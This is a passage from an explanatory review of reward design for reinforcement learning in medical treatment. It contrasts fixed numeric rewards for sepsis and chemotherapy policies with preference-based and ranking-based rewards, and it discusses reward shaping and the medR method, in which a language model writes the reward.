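# Preference-based and ranking-based rewards for reinforcement learning in medicine

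## How reinforcement learning chooses treatments and what the reward does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which action to take in each situation to maximize its total reward over time. In medicine, the situations are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments, such as a drug dose or a switch to another therapy. Before the program can learn, someone must define a good result, usually by assigning numbers, called rewards, to outcomes. Preference-based and ranking-based methods wholly or partly replace these numbers with judgments that one patient's course was better than another's.

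### One patient, four hours at a time

Much of this research concerns sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis accounts for about one in five deaths worldwide, according to *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024). Doctors in intensive care first give fluid through a vein to raise blood pressure, and if that is not enough they add vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. The traditional target is a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, but according to *Artificial intelligence in health care* a single target does not suit sepsis, and the right balance of fluid and vasopressor is still in dispute. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* explains that excess fluid can injure organs, so some patients later need drugs to remove it.

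An invented patient, a 64-year-old woman with pneumonia, reaches the intensive care unit with a mean arterial pressure of 55. Her state is what the program has on record about her at that moment. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) set the pattern for most later work. Its system, the AI Clinician, used 48 variables, from age to urine output, to group similar patients into 750 states. The action is the combination of fluid and vasopressor she receives over the next four hours. Researchers commonly divide each into five dose levels, which makes 25 possible actions. On the scale in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025), 1.5 liters of fluid with no vasopressor is fluid level 3 (one to two liters in four hours) and vasopressor level 0.

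Four hours later her pressure is 60. A change from one state to the next is called a transition. Transitions are partly random, so another patient in the same state might have got worse on the same treatment. Choudhary and colleagues estimated the probabilities by counting how often each next state followed a given state and treatment in the records of about 17,000 patients. Her doctors now start norepinephrine and reduce the fluid. By hour 12 her pressure is steady at 70, and on the third day she leaves the unit. The whole sequence of states and treatments is her trajectory. A policy is a rule that assigns a treatment to every state, including the many she never reached.

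The choice of a four-hour step rests more on convention than on evidence. Ten of the thirteen sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list used only that step. Sun and Tang compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, and the 1-hour and 2-hour policies gave the best and most stable results, but only under one of their two learning set-ups. They had to estimate these results from data that other decision makers produced, which is called off-policy evaluation.

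Each step earns a reward r, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Choudhary and colleagues gave +1 at the end if the patient survived and 0 for everything else, and they set γ to 1. The woman's return is then 0 + 0 + … + 1 = 1, and a policy's expected return is the probability that a patient survives under it. In their simulated intensive care unit, the best possible policy reached 0.88, compared with 0.78 for an estimate of the doctors' policy. A policy that picked treatments at random also reached 0.78, partly because the simulation leaves out treatments that doctors rarely gave, and Choudhary and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions for medical practice from any of these figures. With γ at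 0.99, as in the AI Clinician, a reward of +1 at the eighteenth step (the end of a 72-hour record) shrinks to about 0.84, so earlier survival earns a higher return.

### Treatment regimes and working backward

Biostatisticians call a policy a dynamic treatment regime. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) defines it as a sequence of decision rules, one per decision point, each of which takes the patient's history so far and returns a treatment. The optimal regime is the one that would produce the best average outcome if the whole population followed it. *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* gives a cancer example with two rules: start with one treatment, and give a second if the patient does not go on to surgery. If she still does not, she receives a rescue therapy. Statisticians often work with a single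 final outcome, while computer scientists add up rewards along the way, but the same mathematics applies because a sum of rewards can serve as the final outcome.

A sequence of treatments is hard to choose because the value of today's treatment depends on what the doctors do tomorrow. Backward induction therefore starts from the last decision. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the woman with pneumonia faces only two decisions and that the reward is survival. At the second decision, patients with a steady pressure survive 90% of the time on the best available treatment, and patients whose pressure is still low survive 70% of the time. These are the values of the two states. At the first decision, if fluid alone leads to a steady pressure in half of cases, its value is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.80. If an early vasopressor does so in 80% of cases, its value is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.70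 = 0.86, so the policy starts with the vasopressor. The values 0.80 and 0.86 are Q-values, the expected return of an action now if the best choices follow.

Q-learning estimates such values from data. In biostatistics it amounts to regression, run from the last stage to the first. Wang and Tom simulate 500 patients who have two treatment decisions, one measurement before each (L1 and L2) and a final outcome in which higher is better. They first regress the outcome on the patient's history and the second treatment. The fitted effect of that treatment is 479.88 − 1.54 × L2, which is positive when L2 is below 312, so the rule is to treat below 312. They then compute the outcome that the model predicts for each patient under this rule. A second regression uses this prediction in place of the real outcome and includes only what the doctors knew at the first decision. The fitted effect of the first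 treatment is 167.13 − 0.82 × L1, so the rule is to treat when L1 is below 204.

The average outcome in the simulated data was 999. The model predicts 1,059 with the best decision at the later stage and 1,114 with the best decisions at both stages. These gains depend on the regressions, and Wang and Tom caution that the regime can be wrong if a regression has the wrong form. A straight line is nearly always wrong at the earlier stage, because picking the better of two treatments puts a bend in the curve.

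For long trajectories, programs usually apply the same idea as a small correction that they repeat over many steps. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, write it as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where s is the state, a the action, s′ the state that followed, and α the size of the correction. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The states and actions come from the data, and the Q-values on the right come from earlier rounds of the same calculation. Anyone's idea of a good outcome enters through r and, to a lesser extent, γ.

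### Learning from records alone

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support*, Liu, Ngiam and Feng (2019) considered it unethical and slow to find sepsis doses by trial and error on patients. Some trials randomize patients again at every decision point. Statisticians regard these trials as the best test of a treatment regime, but each covers only the few options in its design. Most medical work therefore uses offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from past records without trying new treatments on anyone.

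If no doctor ever gave a certain dose to patients in a certain state, the records hold no evidence about its effect in that state, but an algorithm may still extrapolate and assign it a high value. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) treats preventing this as a basic requirement. Sun and Tang do so by excluding actions that doctors were unlikely to take, and Choudhary and colleagues drop any treatment with fewer than 20 recorded uses in a given state. Learning from records also assumes that they contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome, which is harder to check. If doctors gave vasopressors mainly to patients who looked ill in ways that nobody wrote down, vasopressors will look worse than they are.

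Within these limits, the program can only rank treatments that doctors have already given, and it ranks them by the reward. Suppose the records hold two patients who arrived in the same state as the woman with pneumonia. One received four liters of fluid and survived with permanent kidney failure. The other received less fluid and an earlier vasopressor, and went home well. If survival earns +1 and death 0, both treatments earn the same reward. A reward that also counts kidney function favors the second treatment. Because nobody tries the policy on patients during learning, nobody sees how a badly chosen reward would affect them.

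In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of reward matters, using 25,370 intensive care stays. They kept the patients and the algorithm the same, so differences between the resulting treatment policies come from the reward. One reward counted survival alone. Another added organ failure and blood lactate, and a third added an early-warning score based on vital signs. The fourth was learned from comparisons between patients' discharge summaries, using the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference. Tan and colleagues then looked at how patients fared as their doctors' doses moved further from those each policy recommended. Mortality rose with distance to nearly the same degree for the policy learned from comparisons (a coefficient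 of 0.48) as for the survival and organ-failure policies (about 0.50). Use of fluid and vasopressors rose much more steeply with distance from the policy learned from comparisons. Tan and colleagues took this as a sign that the policy achieves similar survival with lighter treatment. That interpretation goes further than the data, since doctors may agree with a sparing policy mainly when their patients need little treatment.

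No standard reward exists even for sepsis alone. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its sepsis reward on an organ-failure score, on the grounds that the final outcome alone is less suited to judging a sequence of treatments.

### Scores, rankings and separate goals

Here are three ways the woman's illness might have gone. In A she survives after two days on life support. In B she survives but needs dialysis from the start and still depends on it at day 30. In C she dies on day five, after four days on life support. A judge can express a view of these outcomes in at least four ways.

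| Form | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric score | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Total ranking | first | second | third |
| Partial order | above B and C | below A, incomparable with C | below A, incomparable with B |
| Vector (survival, days on life support) | (1, 2) | (1, 30) | (0, 4) |

Only the numeric score can settle every choice between policies. Suppose one policy brings every patient to B, and another brings half of them to A and half to C. With the scores in the table, the first has an expected return of 60 and the second 50. If B's score were 40 instead, the second policy would have the higher expected return, even though the ranking of the outcomes would be the same. With a total ranking, the judge doesn't have to justify giving B a score of 60, but the ranking alone can't determine which of these two policies is better.

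A partial order is a ranking in which some pairs stay incomparable. Many people would rank B above C, but a patient who dreads long dependence on a machine might not, and a doctor ranking for patients in general may decline to rank the two. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) builds its framework on a single relation, "at least as good as." If A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A, the judge prefers A. If the relation holds in both directions, the judge is indifferent, and if it holds in neither, the outcomes are incomparable. If B then improves slightly, say by one day less on dialysis, a judge who was indifferent between B and C would now prefer B, but a judge who found them incomparable might still find them incomparable. Numeric rewards rule out incomparability, because any two sums can be compared.

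A vector has a separate number for each goal. One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. A dominates B because survival is equal and A has fewer days on life support, and it dominates C because it is better on both goals. Neither B nor C dominates the other. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option dominates. Here it contains only A, or B and C if no treatment can lead to A.

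Scalarization turns the vector back into one number, usually by a weighted sum. If survival has weight w, and days on life support, as a fraction of 30, are subtracted with weight 1 − w, then B scores w − (1 − w) and C scores −(1 − w) × 4/30, so B ranks above C when w exceeds about 0.46. A stays first whatever the weight, so the choice of weight affects only the order of B and C, the pair that Pareto dominance left unranked. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy*, use this type of formula, subtracting weighted toxicity and weighted burden from weighted benefit, with the weights fixed before the analysis. *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* uses a seven-component version for intensive care, with weights that add up to 1.

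Researchers disagree about which of these forms to start from. Some, including Choudhary and colleagues, fix the numbers. They hold that the goal is to maximize each patient's chance of survival, and that a reward of 1 for survival expresses exactly that. Fürnkranz and colleagues hold that precise numbers are often unavailable or largely arbitrary, and that comparisons between states, actions or trajectories are more natural and easier to obtain. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, keep several rewards separate and build a decision aid from them. For schizophrenia, these rewards measure symptom reduction, weight gain and quality of life. *Practical applications of methods to incorporate patient preferences into medical decision models* describes an approach in which individual patients assign their own weights to a set of predefined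 preferences and receive a matching recommendation.

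## The case for a fixed numeric reward and where it breaks down

### Why start from a number

The best argument for a fixed reward is that doctors who disagree about how well a patient is recovering will still agree on whether she is alive, and hospital records show this for nearly everyone. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that a reward with only two values is simpler than one built from clinical scores and harder to get wrong. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (2022) makes lower mortality the primary goal for critically ill patients and reformulates that goal as Q-learning with a discount factor that depends on the patient's state and treatment. Any deep Q-learning program can be adapted to this method by changing one line, and the theoretical properties of Q-learning still hold under mild assumptions.

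When a reward is written as a formula, anyone can also read it, calculate a patient's return by hand and object to a particular number. Because the reward is a single number, backward induction always gives an answer, and statisticians can put a confidence limit on a policy's value.

Even a reward based on death depends on which deaths count. Komorowski and colleagues counted deaths within 90 days. When Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) use survival as a reward in *MEDR*, they count only deaths before discharge from intensive care, so a patient who dies on an ordinary ward two days after leaving the unit counts as a success. They argue that treatment in the unit can't control what happens 60 days later, and that a program penalized for such deaths might learn that stabilizing and discharging patients is a bad idea.

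### A chemotherapy reward in full

Many fixed rewards include more than survival. In 2009, Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng, in *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials*, used Q-learning to choose monthly chemotherapy doses for simulated patients with a generic cancer. In their simulation a higher dose shrinks the tumor but raises toxicity, and both a large tumor and high toxicity raise the risk of death. Zhao (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning Design for Cancer Clinical Trials*, a dissertation that covers the same simulation, writes out the reward for each month:

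| What happens during the month | Reward |
|---|---|
| The patient dies | −60, and nothing else counts |
| Toxicity falls by 0.5 or more | +5 |
| Toxicity rises by 0.5 or more | −5 |
| Tumor size is 0 at the end | +15 |
| The tumor shrinks by 0.5 or more but remains | +5 |
| The tumor grows by 0.5 or more | −5 |

Smaller changes earn nothing, and a surviving patient's total reward is the sum of the toxicity and tumor rewards. Each patient's toxicity and tumor size start between 0 and 2. Zhao and colleagues set the penalty for death at 60 because overall survival is the main outcome in most phase III trials, and they described 15 as a relatively high bonus for a cure. They did not derive either number from data or anyone's stated preferences.

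The reward worked as intended in the simulation. They trained a policy on 1,000 simulated patients over six months and tested it on 200 new ones. The policy gave a six-month survival probability of 0.44, against 0.38 for the best of ten constant doses. The highest constant dose left the smallest tumors but gave a survival probability of only 0.003. One simulated patient received high doses for three months, until the tumor vanished, and almost nothing afterward.

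All of this depends on one set of numbers. Zhao and colleagues wrote that it was "unclear how changing these numbers affects the resulting optimal regimens" and that the question deserved further investigation.

Some arithmetic shows how much could depend on them. Suppose that policy A cures 50% of patients and kills 30%, while policy B cures 20% and kills 10%. The remaining patients earn nothing. With +15 for each cure and a penalty of d for each death, the expected returns are

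A: 0.5 × 15 − 0.3d = 7.5 − 0.3d

B: 0.2 × 15 − 0.1d = 3 − 0.1d

A has the higher return when d, the penalty for a death, is below 22.5, and B does when d is above it. At a penalty of 20, A scores 1.5 and B scores 1. At 60, A scores −10.5 and B scores −3. In this example, the ranking depends only on the ratio of the penalty for a death to the bonus for a cure. Per 100 patients, A brings 30 more cures and 20 more deaths than B, so A ranks higher whenever a death counts for less than 1.5 cures. With a penalty of 60 and a bonus of 15, a death counts for four cures, so B ranks higher.

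Even that ratio depends on how one reads the formula. Taken literally, it gives +15 for every month that ends with a tumor size of 0, and in this simulation a cured tumor never returns. A patient cured in month three who survives to month six would therefore receive the bonus four times, for a total of 60. If every cure in the example added 60, the preference would switch at a penalty of 90, so a penalty of 60 would favor A, the policy under which more patients die.

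### The usual rewards for sepsis

The simplest sepsis reward depends only on whether the patient survives, such as +1 for survival and 0 for death, or +15 and −15. Doubling both numbers doesn't change which policy is best. Making the reward for death negative can change it if the discount factor γ is below 1, because a later death then carries a smaller penalty. Postponing a death therefore raises the return even if the patient dies anyway.

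Many studies add a reward at each step for organ function. The usual measure is the SOFA score, which grades failure in six organ systems and runs from 0 (best) to 24. The other common ingredient is lactate, which rises in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) set the pattern with

r = C₀ · 1[SOFA′ = SOFA and SOFA′ > 0] + C₁ (SOFA′ − SOFA) + C₂ tanh(lactate′ − lactate)

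where the prime marks the value one step later. The first term is a small penalty when the organs are failing and the score has not moved. The function tanh flattens out at −1 and 1, so a very large swing in lactate counts for no more than C₂. At the end, survival earns +15 and death −15. The formula's designers kept the step-by-step terms small so that they would not eclipse the final reward. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) reuses the formula and gives the constants as −0.025, −0.125 and −2.

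*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same two measurements but different constants, and its first term penalizes the current SOFA score at every step. The last row of this table applies both versions to an invented four-hour step in which a patient's SOFA score rises from 8 to 10 while lactate falls from 4 to 3 mmol/L.

| | 2017 version | 2022 version |
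|---|---|---|
| Standing penalty | −0.025 if SOFA is unchanged and above 0 | −0.1 × current SOFA |
| Each point of SOFA increase | −0.125 | −1 |
| Lactate | −2 × tanh(change) | −2 × tanh(change) |
| Survival / death | +15 / −15 | +25 / −25 |
| Reward for the example step | +1.27 | −1.28 |

The 2017 version rewards the step, because a drop of 1 mmol/L in lactate outweighs a rise of up to 12 points in the organ failure score. The 2022 version penalizes it by almost exactly the same amount.

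The reward can use an early-warning score instead of SOFA, such as NEWS2, which adds up points for abnormal breathing, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness. The simplest such reward is k × (NEWS2 − NEWS2′), which is positive when the score falls. Tan and colleagues' comparison includes a reward of this type. Nurses can measure most of these signs without a blood test, so the score updates more often than lactate, but it gives less information about which organs are failing.

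### Where fixed rewards fail

The example step depends on an exchange rate between lactate and organ failure that nobody has justified. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) tested whether such rates matter in practice. They used 1,118 intensive care admissions of patients with severe COVID-19 to learn policies for two ventilator settings, the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths and the share of oxygen in the inhaled air. Their step-by-step reward tracked how well the lungs exchanged gas, and their final reward combined mortality, length of stay and where the patient went after leaving the hospital. They trained policies under six relative weightings of these two rewards, from 0.25 to 8.

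Roggeveen and colleagues found that 17,182 of 138,240 policies scored well in a first round of off-policy evaluation. They then scored each of these policies under the five weightings it had not been trained on, and 44% no longer performed well. Evaluation noise may explain some of these failures, and they say their approach can reduce this noise but not remove it. Still, a doctor who chose one of the 17,182 policies based on its original score would have had only a slightly better than even chance that it would perform well under another reasonable weighting.

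Comparisons between separately published policies are much weaker evidence. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) varied data preparation and modeling choices for a sepsis policy and found the algorithm sensitive to all of them. Two sepsis policies with different rewards may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the reward.

A reward for survival alone avoids most of these exchange rates but gives the program very little to learn from. A 72-hour sepsis record contains 18 decisions and only one result, so it is hard to tell which decision was responsible. The patient may also have been robust enough to survive poor treatment, or too sick for good treatment to save. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* adds that sparse rewards require more data and make off-policy estimates of a policy's value more variable.

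Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward using the same algorithm and the same sepsis patients. Among patients who survived, the policy trained on survival alone chose the doctors' combination of fluid and vasopressor 25.4% of the time, and a policy trained on SOFA did so 27.5% of the time. The survival policy also had a much lower estimated return, −45.3 against −13.1. The gap in returns is weaker evidence against the survival policy than it looks, because Xu and colleagues calculated the returns with a reward written by the language model DeepSeek-R1 rather than the survival reward used to train that policy.

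*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) found a similar pattern. Policies trained with a reward for correcting blood pressure and circulation in the short term matched doctors' choices more closely than policies trained with a reward for survival. But the paper notes that current treatment guidelines pursue much the same short-term goal, so the closer match is partly to be expected. Neither study shows that the policies closer to doctors' choices would save more patients.

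A different problem with frequent rewards is that a measurement can improve while the patient does not. Xu and colleagues give the example of a rule that pays +1 whenever mean arterial pressure is between 70 and 80 mmHg. A program can earn that reward with vasopressors alone, whether or not the infection improves. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* reports that the policy learned from the SOFA-and-lactate reward oddly recommended lower doses of fluid and vasopressors for severely ill patients. One possible reason is that the SOFA score counts vasopressor use as a sign of circulatory failure, so starting the drug can lower the reward even when it helps the patient.

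Xu and colleagues also report that cumulative SOFA-type rewards tracked mortality poorly in their data. They believe that mixing such rewards with a reward for survival teaches a program to hold patients in a safe state without improving their condition. They infer this from the mixed rewards' low scores on the team's own measure of treatment efficiency, and did not observe a policy behaving this way.

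A reward based only on survival also scores all survivors the same, however well they recover. In Tan and colleagues' comparison of rewards, the policy learned from discharge summaries was associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock than policies learned from the standard rewards. Like their result on lighter treatment, these associations may only reflect how ill the patients were. Still, they suggest that policies with similar mortality can differ in ways that patients would notice. Including those differences in the reward requires data that hospitals often lack. Roggeveen and colleagues wanted to reward quality of life, but they had too little data from after discharge, so they used length of stay in intensive care instead.

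Finally, a fixed reward applies the same weights to everyone. In the chemotherapy example, a patient who would accept a one-point increase in the risk of death for a one-point increase in the chance of a cure should choose policy A, and a patient who would require a two-point increase in the chance of a cure should choose B. Any single penalty gives one of them the wrong treatment. Experiments of the kind described above do not test this failure, because retrospective intensive care records seldom include what the patient wanted. Roggeveen and colleagues suggest that doctors and patients could choose together among models trained with different weights, such as ones that prioritize survival or quality of life, but they did not try this.

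### Better engineering

Defenders of numeric rewards can answer that most of these are faults of particular formulas. The oldest repair is reward shaping, which adds frequent feedback without changing the goal. Choose any function Φ of the patient's state, called the potential, and add to each step

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When the program adds up the discounted extra rewards over T steps, everything in the middle cancels:

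Σ γᵗFₜ = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The starting state doesn't depend on the treatment that follows, and the last term is zero if the potential is 0 at the end. The extra rewards then change every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999, as Xu and colleagues recount.

The SOFA-and-lactate reward does not have this form, and the difference can be large. Suppose lactate falls by 1 mmol/L in each of five steps, then rises by 5 mmol/L in a single step. The falls add 5 × 1.52 = 7.6 to the reward, and the rise subtracts only 2.0 because tanh caps it. Lactate is back at its starting level, but the net reward is 5.6, more than a third of the reward for surviving. A properly shaped version would give a net reward of zero over these steps if γ were 1.

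Reward shaping helps with sparse rewards. By design it does not change the underlying goal, so if that goal is survival, all survivors still count the same. The designer must also still find a potential function that helps the program learn.

One candidate is the patient's predicted risk of death. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained a neural network to estimate that risk, f, from current observations and used the fall in its log-odds as the reward:

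r = log[f / (1 − f)] − log[f′ / (1 − f′)]

A drop in the risk of death from 20% to 10% earns a reward of about 0.81. Designers don't have to choose a separate weight for each measurement, because the data determine how strongly each one predicts death. But the network learned from patients who received usual care. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* objects that the same observations may imply a different risk under a new policy, and that this reward lacks the guarantee that shaping provides.

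*TECM* (2025) modifies the organ-failure score, SOFA. SOFA changes only in whole points, so a measurement can improve without reaching the threshold for a better grade. *TECM* replaces each step function with a smooth curve, so patients with the same SOFA score can have different continuous scores. The program receives finer feedback, but that feedback is still based on the same measurements.

### Rewards that past care can support

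A more ambitious repair is to determine which rewards the available records can support. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, write the reward as a weighted sum of features and accept a set of weights only if it passes two tests. Under those weights, the learned policy's value must stay within a set factor of the value of what doctors did, and a lower confidence limit on the learned policy's value must be close to the estimate. If a designer's weights fail, their algorithm searches for the nearest weights that pass.

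They applied this to deciding when to take patients off a ventilator, using records of 6,883 admissions. Their three features were penalties for more than 48 hours on the ventilator, for reinserting the breathing tube, and for abnormal vital signs off the ventilator. A reward that penalized only time on the ventilator gave a policy so unlike past practice that its evaluation had an effective sample size of 2.0, which made the estimate about as reliable as one from two patients. The algorithm moved the weights from (1, 0, 0) to (0.82, 0.13, 0.05), which raised the effective sample size to 13.3. When the algorithm started from equal weights, the effective sample size rose from 79.9 to 95.6.

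These gains make a policy easier to evaluate, which helps when nobody can try it on patients, but they also tie the reward to doctors' existing habits. Most of the weights that passed heavily emphasized abnormal vital signs off the ventilator, and so favored keeping patients on it. Yet Prasad and colleagues say that doctors tend to be too cautious about removing ventilators, which lengthens stays and raises costs, and a reward that must agree with those doctors is poorly suited to correcting that caution.

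### Letting a language model write the reward

The most complete recent attempt is medR, the method that Xu and colleagues published in February 2026. It hands most of the design work to a large language model and then tests the results against patient records. The model first receives summary statistics for every measurement, including how often it is missing and how strongly it correlates with death and with treatment. It picks the most useful ones in repeated runs, a majority vote settles the list, and clinicians check it. The model then writes the reward as a computer program with the form

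R = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a)

Φ(s, t) = δ(t) · Σ ω_f · S_f · U_f

For each measurement f, S_f scores how close the value is to a healthy one, U_f reduces the score if the measurement is old, and ω_f is a weight. The factor δ(t) shrinks the potential over time to discourage long stays, and C(a) penalizes larger doses. In the sample reward for sepsis, a mean arterial pressure of 75 mmHg gets the highest score, a six-hour-old reading counts 37% as much as a fresh one, and the potential halves every 48 hours.

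This reward has the form of reward shaping but lacks its guarantee, because there is no separate reward for survival and the dose penalty does not cancel out over the course of treatment. Xu and colleagues intend this, because they want the program to prefer the gentler of two treatments that lead to the same recovery.

They use survival when choosing among the candidate programs. They score each program on its correlation with three things: survival and stable organ function, up-to-date measurements, and improvement per unit of treatment. They then find the Pareto front and choose the program on it that is closest to an ideal score on all three.

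The tests of medR covered 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 on continuous dialysis, from three databases. The table gives estimated returns for the version that used GPT-4, with 95% intervals.

| | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | −54.5 (−55.5 to −53.5) | −56.9 (−57.3 to −56.6) | −87.6 (−92.5 to −82.8) |
| Survival reward | −45.3 (−46.5 to −44.0) | −31.1 (−32.9 to −29.2) | −35.0 (−51.3 to −17.4) |
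| Step-by-step clinical reward | −13.1 (−14.0 to −12.2) | −25.0 (−26.5 to −23.6) | −39.0 (−51.8 to −26.1) |
| medR | −12.4 (−13.1 to −11.6) | −19.0 (−20.8 to −17.1) | −34.7 (−52.7 to −16.5) |

Xu and colleagues summarize these as improvements of 77%, 67% and 60% over doctors. The percentages refer to returns under the reward that DeepSeek-R1 generated, so they don't directly measure how many patients would live. The comparison with other rewards is more informative, and it shows medR clearly ahead only in ventilation. In sepsis its interval overlaps with that of the clinical reward, and in dialysis all three learned policies are practically tied. Its agreement with doctors in sepsis is also close to that of the clinical reward, at 27.7% versus 27.5%.

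An ablation experiment supports medR's use of changes in potential. Removing them lowered the reward's correlation with survival and stable organs from 0.68 to 0.44 in sepsis and from 0.69 to 0.41 in ventilation. Because medR selects its rewards partly on this correlation, the result shows that the potential helps medR meet its own criteria, but not that it helps patients.

### Which failures medR repairs

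medR deals best with sparse feedback. The program gets a reward every hour, and the feedback comes from changes in the patient's condition, so merely holding a good blood pressure earns nothing. It also goes some way toward separating one survivor from another, since a patient who recovers quickly on little treatment earns more than one who recovers slowly on a lot. Function and quality of life after discharge remain outside the reward.

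The proxy problem is smaller because the dose penalty makes it harder to earn points by forcing up blood pressure with drugs. But the reward still consists of measurements and has no term for death. The shrinking potential favors short stays, including those that end in death. The reward penalizes death only through the dying patient's poor measurements.

The reward still contains exchange rates, but they are harder to see. In the sample sepsis reward, the potential lies between 0 and 1, so a patient's whole recovery can earn at most about 1. Each hour on the highest vasopressor dose subtracts 0.25, so four hours cancel the reward for the largest possible recovery, and patients in severe shock often need vasopressors for longer than that. The language model set this rate when instructed to balance the components so that none would overpower the others.

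Readers can find this out because the reward is a written program, which supports the argument for auditing. The sample reward for dialysis also has problems. Going from the best SOFA score to the worst lowers that part of the reward only from 1 to 0.91, so organ failure hardly counts. The program also uses a variable it never defines, so it would not run as printed. Xu and colleagues call for human oversight and prospective testing before anyone uses such rewards in a clinic.

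medR does nothing about the last failure. It tailors the reward to a disease and a group of patients, and then gives every patient in the group the same weights. A patient who would put up with days of vasopressors for a slightly better chance of survival gets the same reward function as one who would not.

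## Learning from ranked treatment histories without scores

A designer, a statistical model or a language model sets the numbers in the rewards described so far. Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that in medicine nobody should have to set them. They write that a numeric reward is "extremely hard to specify and will always be subject to debate." Their main example is the chemotherapy reward that penalizes a death by 60. They count twelve numbers in it that someone had to choose, four thresholds and eight scores. They also write that Zhao and colleagues, who designed the reward, had noticed how strongly these numbers influence the results, but Zhao and colleagues wrote only that the influence was unclear.

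Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues kept the simulated cancer patients but replaced the reward with comparisons of trajectories, or treatment histories. They published a first version in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011) and added most of the theory a year later.

### The simulated patients

The simulator reduces a patient to two numbers, tumor size Y and toxicity X. Each month the doctor chooses a dose D between 0 and 1, and one month later

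Y′ = Y + 0.15 · max(X, X₀) − 1.2 (D − 0.5), as long as Y > 0

X′ = X + 0.10 · max(Y, Y₀) + 1.2 (D − 0.5)

where X₀ and Y₀ are the values at the start of treatment. Doses above 0.5 push the tumor down and toxicity up, and doses below 0.5 do the reverse. Each problem also makes the other worse. Once the tumor size reaches 0, it stays there.

Patients die at a rate of λ = exp(−4 + Y + X) per month, and the chance of dying during a month is 1 − exp(−λ), with λ summed over the month. If Y + X stayed at 2 for a month, 13% of patients would die, compared with 63% if it stayed at 4.

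Suppose a patient has a tumor size of 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5. After a month on the full dose, her tumor shrinks to 0.98 and her toxicity rises to 1.25. On a dose of 0.1, her tumor would grow to 2.06 and her toxicity would fall to 0.17. Tumor size and toxicity add up to 2.23 either way, because the dose enters the two equations with opposite signs and cancels out. The death rate depends only on this sum, so while any tumor remains, no dose makes the coming month safer than another, and the sum keeps rising. It can fall only if the tumor is eliminated and the dose is then cut so that toxicity drops. This is why Zhao's learned policy gave one patient high doses for three months and almost nothing afterward. It is also why a method for this problem has to compare whole trajectories, since the benefit of a high dose appears only months later.

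Zhao and colleagues did not distinguish reversible from irreversible toxicity. Every side effect in their model can wear off, which favors a policy of heavy early treatment.

### A rule in place of the reward

Fürnkranz and colleagues compare two six-month trajectories as follows:

- If the patient survives in one and dies in the other, the one with survival is better.
- If the patient dies in both, the two are incomparable.
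- If the patient survives in both, one is at least as good as the other when its worst toxicity and its final tumor size are both no higher.

The last part is Pareto dominance on two goals. Here are five invented trajectories.

| Trajectory | Result | Worst toxicity | Final tumor size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Survives | 2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | Survives | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Survives | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 4 | Dies in month 1 | – | – |
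| 5 | Dies in month 6 | – | – |

Trajectory 1 ranks above trajectory 2, and all three trajectories in which the patient survived rank above the two in which the patient died. Trajectories 1 and 3 are incomparable, although 3 has only slightly less toxicity than 1 and leaves a large tumor. Trajectories 4 and 5 are also incomparable, although one patient lived five months longer than the other. The rule doesn't require deciding how to weigh toxicity against tumor size, but it leaves some pairs unranked even though nearly every doctor would have a preference.

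### Ranking policies, doses and states

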